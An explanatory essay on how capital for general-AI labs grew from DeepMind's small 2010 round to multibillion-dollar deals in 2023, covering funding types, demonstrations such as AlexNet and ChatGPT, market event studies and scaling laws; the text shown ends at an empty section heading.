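# Why capital for general AI went from scarce to abundant after 2012, and how fast it could reverse

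## From a two-million-dollar round to billion-dollar deals, 2010 to 2023

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Most AI products of the 2010s did one thing, such as recognising photographs or translating text. A general system would do those things and also follow a physics paper, write a novel and manage an electricity grid. The last three examples come from Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, published in The Economist's magazine *1843* in 2019.

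A general AI lab is an organisation whose stated aim is to build general AI. Capability funding is the money a lab spends on researchers, chips and data centres to make its AI more powerful, no matter who supplies it. Safety funding is separate and much smaller, and pays for work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI.

Funding to build general AI grew from almost nothing to billions of dollars in little more than a decade. DeepMind, a London company that set out to build AGI, raised about $2.3 million from its main backer in 2010, and outside investors ended up owning nearly half of the company. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in the American lab OpenAI, and Amazon and Google, about a month apart, promised a combined total of up to $6 billion to a rival lab, Anthropic.

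There are six main explanations for why capital for general AI became abundant. One is that striking demonstrations changed investors' minds. Another is that scaling results let labs forecast what a larger model would do. Others are that good researchers were scarce, that rich technology companies were competing with each other, and that a few patrons believed in the field early. The sixth is that the money is part of an investment cycle and will leave, as it has before.

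### DeepMind looks for investors

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a recent doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg, a researcher preoccupied with AGI, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from Hassabis's school days. Their business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis recalled in an interview that Britain had few venture capitalists and that the plan left people "quite confused" (McDowell, 2026).

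Refusing to fund DeepMind was reasonable by venture capital's standards. A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies, expects most of them to fail, and needs a few to become very valuable within about ten years. DeepMind had no product and no revenue, the first two reasons for refusing that an angel investor gives in Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026). It also had little plan for getting either. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which retells parts of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, describes a science experiment with no thought of a product that might earn investors a return. Hodson reports, however, that by the time of the sale to Google, Hassabis had sketched a business in which games would pay for the research.

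Scientists gave investors little reassurance. A prominent AI researcher told Hassabis that his idea for solving intelligence was "just nonsense", and the field still remembered the AI winters, when funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and late 1980s after grand promises. The accounts of near-universal refusal come from Hassabis, his biographer and an investor who was not present, all of whom knew how the story ended when they told it. Still, the lengths to which the founders went suggest that they had few other options.

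One early backer, the British angel investor David Gammon, said he was ready to invest but wanted his family's approval first. Hassabis and Suleyman went to his house and pitched to his wife and their three teenage sons, and the family voted yes.

The larger cheque took longer to arrange. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco-area conference about machines outgrowing human intelligence. Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he needed a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who funded the event. Thiel was an unusual prospect, having told the previous year's audience that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long to arrive.

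Hassabis won Thiel's attention at a party in Thiel's home by talking about chess, particularly why the bishop and the knight have equal value but different strengths, according to a New York Times account retold in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) also credits Yudkowsky, a writer on the future of AI who had influenced Thiel, with helping to bring the two sides together.

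### What the first round cost

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. The money goes to the company, not the founders. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares after the round.

Suppose the founders hold 1,000,000 shares, and an investor pays £1 million for 250,000 new ones, or £4 each. The investor now owns a fifth of the 1,250,000 shares, and the post-money valuation, which is the latest share price multiplied by the total number of shares, is £5 million. A year later another investor pays £5 million for 312,500 new shares at £16 each, which raises the valuation to £25 million. The first investor's stake has shrunk to 16% but is worth £4 million on paper. Nobody has paid £25 million for the company, and if the next buyer offers £2 a share, the valuation falls accordingly.

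Accounts of DeepMind's first round differ on how much it raised. Hodson writes that the company raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. Blockworks reports that Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind in December 2010. SignHouse's *DeepMind Revenue and Growth Statistics (2024)* puts the first round at $3.29 million and dates it to 23 February 2011.

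Most of the disagreement over the size of the round comes from mixing pounds and dollars. A pound bought roughly $1.54 to $1.62 that winter, so Thiel's £1.4 million was $2.2 million or $2.3 million, and the whole £2 million round was a little over $3 million. The famous two million dollars is therefore Thiel's part. The British company register, in Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, lists one issue of shares on 22 December 2010 and another on 25 February 2011, which is consistent with Thiel's fund paying first and the others following.

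The claim that Founders Fund's £1.4 million bought nearly half of DeepMind is harder to reconcile with later shareholdings. At that price, £2 million would have bought about two-thirds of the company. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Founders Fund held 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares, or 27%, and Hassabis held 3,435,605, or 21%, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. If neither had bought or sold shares since the first round, a 47% stake for the fund after that round implies 36% for Hassabis. The other investors' money would have bought about 20%, which brings the total above 100% before counting Legg's and Suleyman's shares.

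So either the other investors paid a much higher price than Thiel or, more likely, "nearly half" is the combined stake of all the outside investors, with Founders Fund holding about a third. Either way, the round valued DeepMind at between $5 million and $7 million, compared with about $1 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

### Later rounds, and a near miss

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that this couple of million dollars was DeepMind's entire funding and that the founders took no salary. He said the money was running out while their software still could not win a point at the video game Pong, and he wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. DeepMind went back to investors, and Companies House lists three more share issues between 28 December 2011 and 24 February 2012. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined the board around then and ended up with about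 1% of the company.

Funding a company in successive rounds like this is called staged financing. Investors can put in a little money, see what happens and then decide whether to put in more. The company bears financing risk, which means it can be sound and still fail because investors decline the next round.

DeepMind's third round showed that an early backer could withdraw even without losing faith in AGI. Hassabis wanted $65 million for this Series C, about twenty times the first round. The round was nearly complete when Thiel's Founders Fund went back on a promise of $10 million. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, and the company almost missed its payroll. A *Book review* of the Mallaby biography on the forum LessWrong says Thiel had liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because the bet was contrarian, but by late 2012 found it too expensive and too mainstream. The review calls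 the second complaint bizarre for that date, and it is hard to disagree when the company was struggling to pay its staff. As far as anyone reports, Thiel still believed in AGI.

By 2013 Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California, according to another *Book Review* of the same biography, in the newsletter Millicosm. He stopped fundraising when he sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014.

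### Five kinds of money

Until then, DeepMind relied on venture equity, the sale of shares to investors. Investors get part of the company and usually some say in running it, but they have no claim to repayment if it fails.

When a parent company funds its own lab from its research budget, there is no funding round and no valuation. In 2017, on Hodson's figures, DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone, charged other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet, £54 million for services, and lost £282 million. That loss was well over a hundred times the size of DeepMind's first round, but it appeared in no list of deals. SignHouse records revenue tripling to £826 million in 2020 and a first profit of £43.8 million, but DeepMind's customers were Alphabet companies, so the profit depended largely on what one part of the group agreed to pay another.

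A lab owned by a large company can draw on its parent's cash. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* describes Google as a parent that "prints cash", and reports that it relies least on debt to build for AI among the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres. The drawback is that the lab depends on a single funder, which also owns it. Hassabis and Suleyman at one point recruited the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years, but Google kept the lab.

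OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit backed by promised donations, which buy no shares. Donors can be more patient than investment funds because they expect nothing back, but they are also under little obligation to give all they promised.

Cloud credits are investment or support given as computing power instead of cash. A company with data centres gives a lab, say, $500 million worth of computing time on its machines. Because computing is the main cost of training a large model, the lab would have spent much of the cash on computing anyway. The credits are still worth less to the lab than cash, because it cannot use them to pay salaries and they tie it to one supplier. They also cost the company less than their face value, which is the price it would charge a customer.

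The fifth kind is debt, which the borrower must repay with interest however the research turns out. A lab with large losses and little to pledge as security is a poor candidate for a loan, so labs borrowed little before 2023. In August 2023 CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. Amazon's first payment to Anthropic that autumn was a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

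### The main deals

In several of these deals, the company did not receive the full announced sum upfront. Paying in stages is ordinary practice in venture capital. The model contract terms of the BVCA, the British venture capital trade body, include optional wording under which investors pay part of the money at once and a second part, or tranche, only if the company meets agreed milestones. Another option gives investors the right, but not the obligation, to buy the second tranche at the original price.

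The table lists the headline sum beside the money that arrived. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection come from the companies themselves unless labelled as reports. Inflection is a lab that Suleyman co-founded in 2022 after leaving Google.

| Year | Lab | Headline sum | What arrived | Kind of money | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | DeepMind | about £2m ($3.2m) | the full sum | venture equity | Founders Fund (£1.4m), David Gammon, others |
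| 2012–13 | DeepMind | $65m target | a $10m promise fell through; another investor stepped in | venture equity | venture funds and individuals |
| 2014 | DeepMind | $400m to $650m (reports) | went to shareholders, not to research | purchase of the company | Google |
| 2015 | OpenAI | $1bn pledge | about $130m over the following years | donations | Elon Musk and others |
| 2017 | DeepMind | none | £282m loss for the year | corporate budget | Alphabet |
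| 2019 | OpenAI | $1bn | partly cloud credits | stake with a cap on profits | Microsoft |
| 2021 | Anthropic | $124m | the full sum | venture equity | Jaan Tallinn and others |
| 2022 | Anthropic | $580m | the full sum | venture equity | mostly Sam Bankman-Fried's companies |
| January 2023 | OpenAI | $10bn (reports) | a fraction by November 2023 (reports) | cash and cloud credits | Microsoft |
| May 2023 | Anthropic | $450m | the full sum | venture equity | Spark Capital, Google, others |
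| June 2023 | Inflection | $1.3bn | a mix of cash and cloud credits (reports) | equity | Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates, others |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | up to $4bn | $1.25bn at first, the rest by March 2024 | convertible notes | Amazon |
| October 2023 | Anthropic | up to $2bn | $500m at first (reports) | staged investment | Google |

Reports of DeepMind's sale price vary because Google confirmed the purchase but never announced the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), a news agency story from the day of the confirmation, gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. Hodson later put the price at $600 million and Blockworks at $650 million.

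The gap between what funders promise and what they have paid can be large. Donors had given OpenAI roughly an eighth of the 2015 pledge by the time it stopped relying on them. Amazon and Google promised Anthropic $6 billion in the autumn of 2023 and handed over $1.75 billion at the start. Microsoft paid slowly, but by September 2025 it had supplied $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI since 2019. The date when capital became abundant can therefore differ by a year or more depending on whether it is based on announcements or bank transfers.

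The investors changed as well. Until 2018 the money for independent labs came from rich individuals and venture funds. From 2019 the largest sums came from companies that sell computing power, and the labs spent part of that money renting computing power from them. Terms also improved for the labs. DeepMind gave investors nearly half of the company for about $3 million. Inflection, at about a year old, raised $1.3 billion at a reported valuation of $4 billion, which gave investors about a third.

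### Why totals for "AI start-ups" are a poor guide

Annual totals for investment in AI start-ups don't measure funding for general AI. Most of the companies they count use AI for a particular job, such as reading medical scans, detecting fraud or steering cars, and don't intend to build general AI. Companies also adopt the AI label when it is fashionable, which raises the total without changing anyone's research.

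The totals also leave out much of the important funding. DeepMind drops out in 2014, just as its spending starts to rise sharply, because the totals cover start-up investment and not corporate budgets. They usually exclude donations to non-profit labs as well. And when a database records a deal of "up to $4 billion" in the month it is announced, it includes money that may never arrive, or may arrive later or as computing time.

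Data for the early years are thin. Tech.eu's *UK startup funding in 2011* counts €52 million in Series A rounds, usually a company's first substantial sale of shares to venture funds, across the United Kingdom that year. Marketing was the largest sector, and AI was not among the top eight. That agrees with Hassabis's memory of a small and uninterested market, but a sector table with no line for AI cannot show how little of the money went to general AI. A better but slower method is to go through the labs that said they were building general AI and find out who funded them, in what form and when.

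By 2026 the deals of 2023 looked small. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for that year, according to Axios, more than the $10 billion Microsoft had reportedly promised it in January 2023.

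## The view that demonstrations changed investors' minds

The simplest explanation is that investors changed their minds when they saw AI work in public demonstrations. This view assumes that investors could not judge the theory behind a general AI lab, which even specialists disputed, but could see from a public result on a hard task that the method worked. It also assumes that each result raised the odds they gave to general AI, until a bet that had looked absurd in 2010 looked reasonable.

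The more likely a dead-end method is to produce a result, the less that result should raise confidence in the method. Suppose an investor thinks a lab's method has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to general AI, or odds of 1 to 99. She then sees a result that is five times as likely if the method leads to general AI as if it doesn't. Her odds become 5 to 99, a chance of just under 5%. A result that is equally likely either way should leave her estimate at 1%, however impressive it is.

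AI already had a record of impressive results that did not generalise. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes how TD-Gammon had taught itself to play backgammon at a superhuman level about twenty years earlier. Researchers who tried the same approach on chess and Go had much less success, and many concluded that it worked only for backgammon. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with methods that were of little use outside chess.

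### AlexNet, 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest to classify them. Programs trained on about 1.2 million photographs and sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.

In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights instead of following rules written by a programmer. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that the correct label was missing from the five AlexNet rated most likely for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions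 of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of 15 million images. A single network without that extra training had an error of 18.2%, still eight points ahead of the runner-up. Training one such network took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

Most computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two of AlexNet. In a prologue to a later reprint of the AlexNet paper, the Toronto team recall that a leading conference had earlier rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another neural network researcher, because a network that learned everything from data gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

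Companies moved about as fast. Google bought the Toronto team's tiny company in March 2013, within six months of the contest. By 2015, Facebook had put LeCun in charge of its AI research, and the Chinese search company Baidu had hired Andrew Ng, another well-known researcher, to lead its own, according to The Conversation's *AI 'cheating' scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport*.

These companies had also seen evidence from outside contests. *Deep Learning from Speech Analysis/Recognition to Language/Multimodal Processing* (Deng, 2014) describes how Deng and his colleagues at Microsoft used neural networks to cut the error rate on a standard speech recognition test from about 23% to under 15%, after more than ten years without improvement. The gain grew with the amount of training data. By Deng's figures, the networks made about 7% fewer errors than the older method when trained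 on three hours of recorded speech, 17% fewer with a day or two, and a third fewer with 309 hours. The work began in 2009, so Microsoft had its own reasons to believe in neural networks well before AlexNet.

AlexNet did much less for DeepMind, the one company trying to raise money for general AI. Thiel's fund backed out of DeepMind's third round in the months around the contest. He reportedly found the bet too mainstream by then, so AlexNet's public success may even have discouraged him. AlexNet persuaded companies that neural networks would improve products they already sold, such as photo search, but it didn't show whether anyone could build general AI or make money from trying.

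### DeepMind's Atari player, 2013

DeepMind's own demonstration was closer to its stated aim. In December 2013 Mnih and colleagues described a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. The program received only the screen's pixels, the score and the list of moves it could make, not the rules. The team used the same network and settings for every game, which mattered more to the case for general AI than any single score.

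The table gives average scores. The expert's figures are medians after about two hours of play on each game.

| Game | Random play | DeepMind's program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

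The program beat the expert at three games, including Pong, at which DeepMind's earlier software could not win a point. At Seaquest it scored 6% of the expert's total. Mnih and colleagues explain that the games it played worst need long-term strategy, which is what an investor hoping for general AI would most want to see.

Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind on 26 January 2014, less than two months after the paper appeared. The Conversation credits the Atari program with triggering the purchase. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) gives another account, citing a report by the technology site Re/code that Google was largely buying the staff and that its chief executive, Larry Page, led the deal himself. According to the *Book review* in Millicosm, Page first took an interest because Elon Musk, a small shareholder in DeepMind, bragged to him about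 the company.

These accounts are compatible, but they imply that the published paper played a modest part. Hassabis negotiated over autonomy and an oversight committee as well as the price, and Google had to outbid Musk, which would all have been hard to do in a few weeks over Christmas. If the Atari work persuaded Page, he had probably seen it before the public did.

DeepMind's sale also showed investors who had turned the company down for lack of revenue that a larger company might pay for the research alone. Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors earned a return of 5,000%, or about fifty times their money, from a company with no product.

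### AlphaGo, and the case against games

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and many experts had expected that programs would need another decade to beat the best players. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and a later version, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger by playing only against itself.

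It is hard to find any investment in general AI that resulted from AlphaGo's win in Seoul in March 2016. Alphabet already owned DeepMind, so outsiders could not invest in it, and Alphabet kept funding the lab as it had since 2014. Outside Alphabet, the main candidate for new money was OpenAI, but its donors had made their pledge three months before the match. Its first large investment came from Microsoft in July 2019, more than three years after the match.

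Critics of the demonstration view argue that victories at games impressed the public far more than the people who controlled the money, who could see that a Go program offered nothing to sell. The best evidence is an email from June 2019 in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, dismissed game-playing "stunts", a month before his company invested in OpenAI. OpenAI's software had beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2 that April, and without the email the win would look like a plausible reason for the investment, which shows the danger of inferring causes from dates.

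Defenders reply that games influenced investors indirectly, by attracting researchers and rivals whom investors then followed. Part of this is well supported. The Atari work helped make DeepMind worth buying, and according to the *Book review*, Musk helped found OpenAI because he did not trust Google with DeepMind. But OpenAI opened in December 2015, before AlphaGo's match in Seoul, so this account fits Atari better than AlphaGo. Defenders who make this reply also give up part of the original argument, because investors who followed researchers and competitors were not judging the demonstrations for themselves.

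### GPT-3, 2020

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a text. It had 175 billion weights, about 3,000 times as many as AlexNet. Its novelty was that a user could give it a new task by typing a few examples, with no further training. When OpenAI asked people to distinguish short news articles written by GPT-3 from ones written by human journalists, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

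On the odds argument, GPT-3 was much stronger evidence than a Go champion. It could translate, answer trivia questions and add two-digit numbers without having been designed for those tasks, while a program built only for Go can do none of them. GPT-3 also changed the mind of at least one expert who had bet on other methods. *Race Dynamics And Safety Coordination Failure* (2026), Rosa Del Mar's digest of an interview with the biographer Sebastian Mallaby, reports that Hassabis had thought language models could not lead to general intelligence because their words had no connection to the physical world, and that GPT-3 made him reconsider.

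Substantial money followed GPT-3, but it came from few investors. Microsoft bought an exclusive licence to the model in September 2020 and invested in OpenAI again in 2021. Several of GPT-3's creators left to found Anthropic, which raised about $700 million in 2021 and 2022. Microsoft had backed OpenAI before GPT-3, and Anthropic's main backers, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were already worried about advanced AI. Most venture funds stayed out for another two years, although GPT-3 was on sale and doubters could have asked a developer for a trial.

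### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could talk to a language model. The model was an improved relative of GPT-3, but a smaller research advance than GPT-3 had been. The LessWrong *Book review* reports that OpenAI rushed the release after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar, and that OpenAI's staff had no idea how popular it would be. OpenAI did not plan it as a demonstration for investors.

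ChatGPT had a million users within five days of launch. The bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months later, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then. In February OpenAI began selling a subscription for $20 a month.

The earlier demonstrations had all been about what AI systems could do. Even an investor who believed every one of them could expect a return only if general AI arrived or a larger company bought the lab first. ChatGPT showed that millions of people wanted to use a system well short of general AI, and that some would pay for it. An investor could now expect revenue within the life of her fund without having any opinion on general AI. This answered the objection that stopped most investors in 2010 far more directly than a better test score could.

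The sums that followed were much larger. Reports of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI came within eight weeks. Between January and October 2023, funders promised a total of up to $17.75 billion to OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Google also responded quickly, announcing its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and merging its two main AI research groups in April.

The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more in OpenAI. The release can't have started those talks, though it may well have raised the price.

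### What share prices and bonds reveal

Financial markets offer a more systematic test, because prices move every day and thousands of investors set them. An event study compares how prices move around a piece of news with how they would normally have moved.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, did this for ChatGPT's release. They asked an OpenAI model to score 19,265 task descriptions from a US government database of occupations. A task counted as exposed if tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took without loss of quality. They averaged the scores for each occupation and then, using millions of public employee profiles, for each listed American company. They then compared the fifth of companies with the most exposed workforces to the fifth with the least exposed.

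In the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by more than 0.4 percentage points a day. A revised version of the paper by Eisfeldt and colleagues puts the total gap for those two weeks at 5%. By the end of March 2023 the gap was over 9%. The gap was about as large when they compared companies within the same industry, so it was not just a rally in technology shares. It kept widening for weeks, which suggests that investors needed time to work out what the news meant.

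The design's weakness is that it relies on one event, so anything else that favoured companies with many office workers that fortnight would count as an effect of ChatGPT. The effect also reflects a narrower bet than one on general AI. Investors were betting that certain employers would save labour or make it more productive, and they could do so while thinking general AI was a fantasy.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured companies' exposure by how closely their share prices moved with growth in the use of AI models. Around 29 releases by leading developers between 2024 and 2026, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five trading days. After allowing for other known influences on returns, the difference fell to 0.9% and the evidence for it was weaker. The response to 36 releases by other developers was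 smaller. Exposed companies also did better in weeks without a leading release, by 0.34% a week, which is more than half the 0.60% average across all weeks, so major launches do not account for all of their advantage.

Other investors learned from the same kind of news that they stood to lose. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) is an exploratory study of announcements early that year about AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It found that trading rose almost as much in a comparison group as in the IT service companies that agents might replace. The steepest price falls were among the companies whose revenue was most at risk.

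*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) comes closest to testing whether releases raise the odds investors give to general AI. It examines US government bonds, whose interest payments do not depend on any AI company's profits. In standard theory, interest rates should rise if investors expect to be much richer in future or fear that AI will kill everyone, because either belief gives them less reason to save. Greater uncertainty would push rates down, because people save more as a precaution.

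Long-term interest rates fell around the time of 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the fall stood out from the changes around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. In a 30-day window, the result was too uncertain to remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

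The fall in rates is hard to reconcile with the view that investors were raising their odds of an AI boom. Andrews and Farboodi offer several possible explanations: investors expected slower growth in consumption, they thought an extreme outcome less likely, or AI profits went to wealthy people who put much of the money into safe bonds. Their data cannot show which is right. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that rates fell after releases of closed models, which only the developer can run or license, and rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors were therefore responding to who would control the technology as well as to how good it was.

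Andrews and Farboodi also checked Metaculus, a public forecasting site where hobbyists predict when general AI will arrive. The typical forecast moved earlier after 17 of the 30 flagship model releases and later after the other 13, so the premise that each result raised the odds is too strong. On broader questions about AI's abilities, those 13 releases still looked like mildly good news.

### New believers and old ones with a reason to act

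A demonstration can bring in money by changing an investor's mind or by giving an already convinced investor an occasion to act. The investment follows the demonstration in both cases, so the investor's earlier actions are better evidence of which happened than the timing is.

Thiel backed DeepMind in 2010 without a demonstration. Google already had a neural network team when it bought DeepMind, and that team's software had learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos in 2012. Microsoft had been funding OpenAI for more than three years before ChatGPT came out. Public results helped determine when these funders invested and how much. Amazon and the venture funds that had ignored GPT-3 seem more likely to have changed their minds. Amazon had not backed a general AI lab before it invested in Anthropic, ten months after ChatGPT. But these investors may have changed their minds about demand for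 chatbots rather than about general AI.

The timing of demonstrations matters because labs need a new round of funding every year or two. At each round, investors have to agree on a price and defend it to the people whose money they manage. A recent success makes that easier. In a year without one, even investors who are already convinced may hold back, which adds to the lab's financing risk.

Investors won over by ChatGPT were attracted by its customers, and labs' user numbers and revenue are reported every few months. Unlike a Go program's win over the champion, a chatbot's subscriber numbers can later fall. If growth stalled, these investors, who supplied much of the new money in 2023, would have reason to leave even if their view of general AI had not changed.

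## The view that scaling results made spending predictable

Investors can judge from a demonstration what a lab has already done, but it is a poor guide to what a larger investment would achieve, and by 2019 the investments were getting large. On the scaling view, capital became abundant because labs learned to forecast those results. They trained small models, measured how error fell as the models grew, and used the trend to predict how a model a hundred times bigger would perform. Research is normally a gamble, but according to this view, scaling results made general AI somewhat more like engineering, where a bridge builder knows roughly how much more steel a longer span needs.

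A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, its data or its training compute (the total number of calculations used to train it) grows. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes these formulas as power laws, which look like straight lines when both axes of a chart are logarithmic. Straight lines are easy to extend, which is most of the formulas' appeal to people planning budgets.

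A language model's error is called its loss. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it after the preceding words, and the loss for a test text is the average over all its tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of equally likely tokens, so a loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20.

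### The curves that researchers fitted

The idea did not start at a general AI lab. At Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on larger and larger slices of each dataset and plotted the error on new examples. In all four areas, once the dataset was big enough, the error followed roughly the same kind of formula:

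error = a × (amount of data)^−b + c

Here b sets how steeply error falls, and c is the error that no amount of data removes. Error fell much more slowly for language than for speech or images, and theory could not explain the values of b. The team still argued that the curves could guide the design of computing systems.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for language alone, over a far wider range, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with as few as 768 parameters, the adjustable weights of a network, and as many as 1.5 billion. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. One measure of the network's proportions could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on loss, so a lab could make progress without first discovering a new design. Loss on separate collections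 of books and Wikipedia articles, which were not used for training, fell in step with loss on the web text.

For a lab that splits its compute sensibly between model size and data, the fitted formula was:

loss = (K ÷ compute)^0.050

K is a constant that depends on how the researchers split text into tokens. The exponent, 0.050, determines how much the loss falls as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, which is an 11% drop. The drop is the same whether a lab's spending on compute rises from $1 million to $10 million or from $100 million to $1 billion.

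The table applies the exponent to an imaginary lab whose first run costs $1 million and ends with a loss of 3.00, assuming the price of computing stays constant.

| Cost of the run | Loss | Perplexity | Fall in loss per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.00 | 20 | |
| $10 million | 2.67 | 14.5 | 0.036 |
| $100 million | 2.38 | 10.8 | 0.0032 |
| $1 billion | 2.12 | 8.4 | 0.00029 |

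A million dollars buys about a ninth to a twelfth as much in each row as in the row above. To halve the loss, the lab would need 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute.

The best argument for the scaling view is that the trend held when OpenAI trained much larger models. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the 2020 study, and its loss was close to the extrapolated curve. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Such a prediction would be very useful to a manager who must approve a run costing tens of millions of dollars. The lab could still botch the run, but the problem would show up early as a departure from the curve.

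### Hoffmann's correction

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a lab with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. On their figures, a lab with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

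Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

loss = E + A ÷ size^α + B ÷ data^β

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because some words in a novel would surprise any reader and no amount of spending would make them predictable. Kaplan and colleagues had accepted that their curve must flatten before the loss reached zero, but they saw no sign in their data of where it would.

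In practice, this meant that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow 3.2 times. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It compared Chinchilla with Gopher, which had used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025). Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points ahead of Gopher.

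Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the OpenAI team's error in the split mainly to the training schedule, which the earlier study had held fixed for models of different sizes. A scaling law therefore describes the results of one training recipe. OpenAI's forecasts of loss were sound for its own recipe, but labs had been paying for models several times larger than they needed. Correcting the error helped funders, since the same money could buy more. It also made models cheaper to run for customers, because a smaller model does fewer calculations per answer. But labs now needed far more text. A thousandfold increase in compute calls for 32 times the data under Hoffmann's rule and about 6.5 times under Kaplan's.

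Even the corrected law was less exact than it appeared. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data from Hoffmann's team at DeepMind and refitted the formula. The refit supported increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. But the margins of error the team had reported for one of its three methods were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

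### From the curve to the budget

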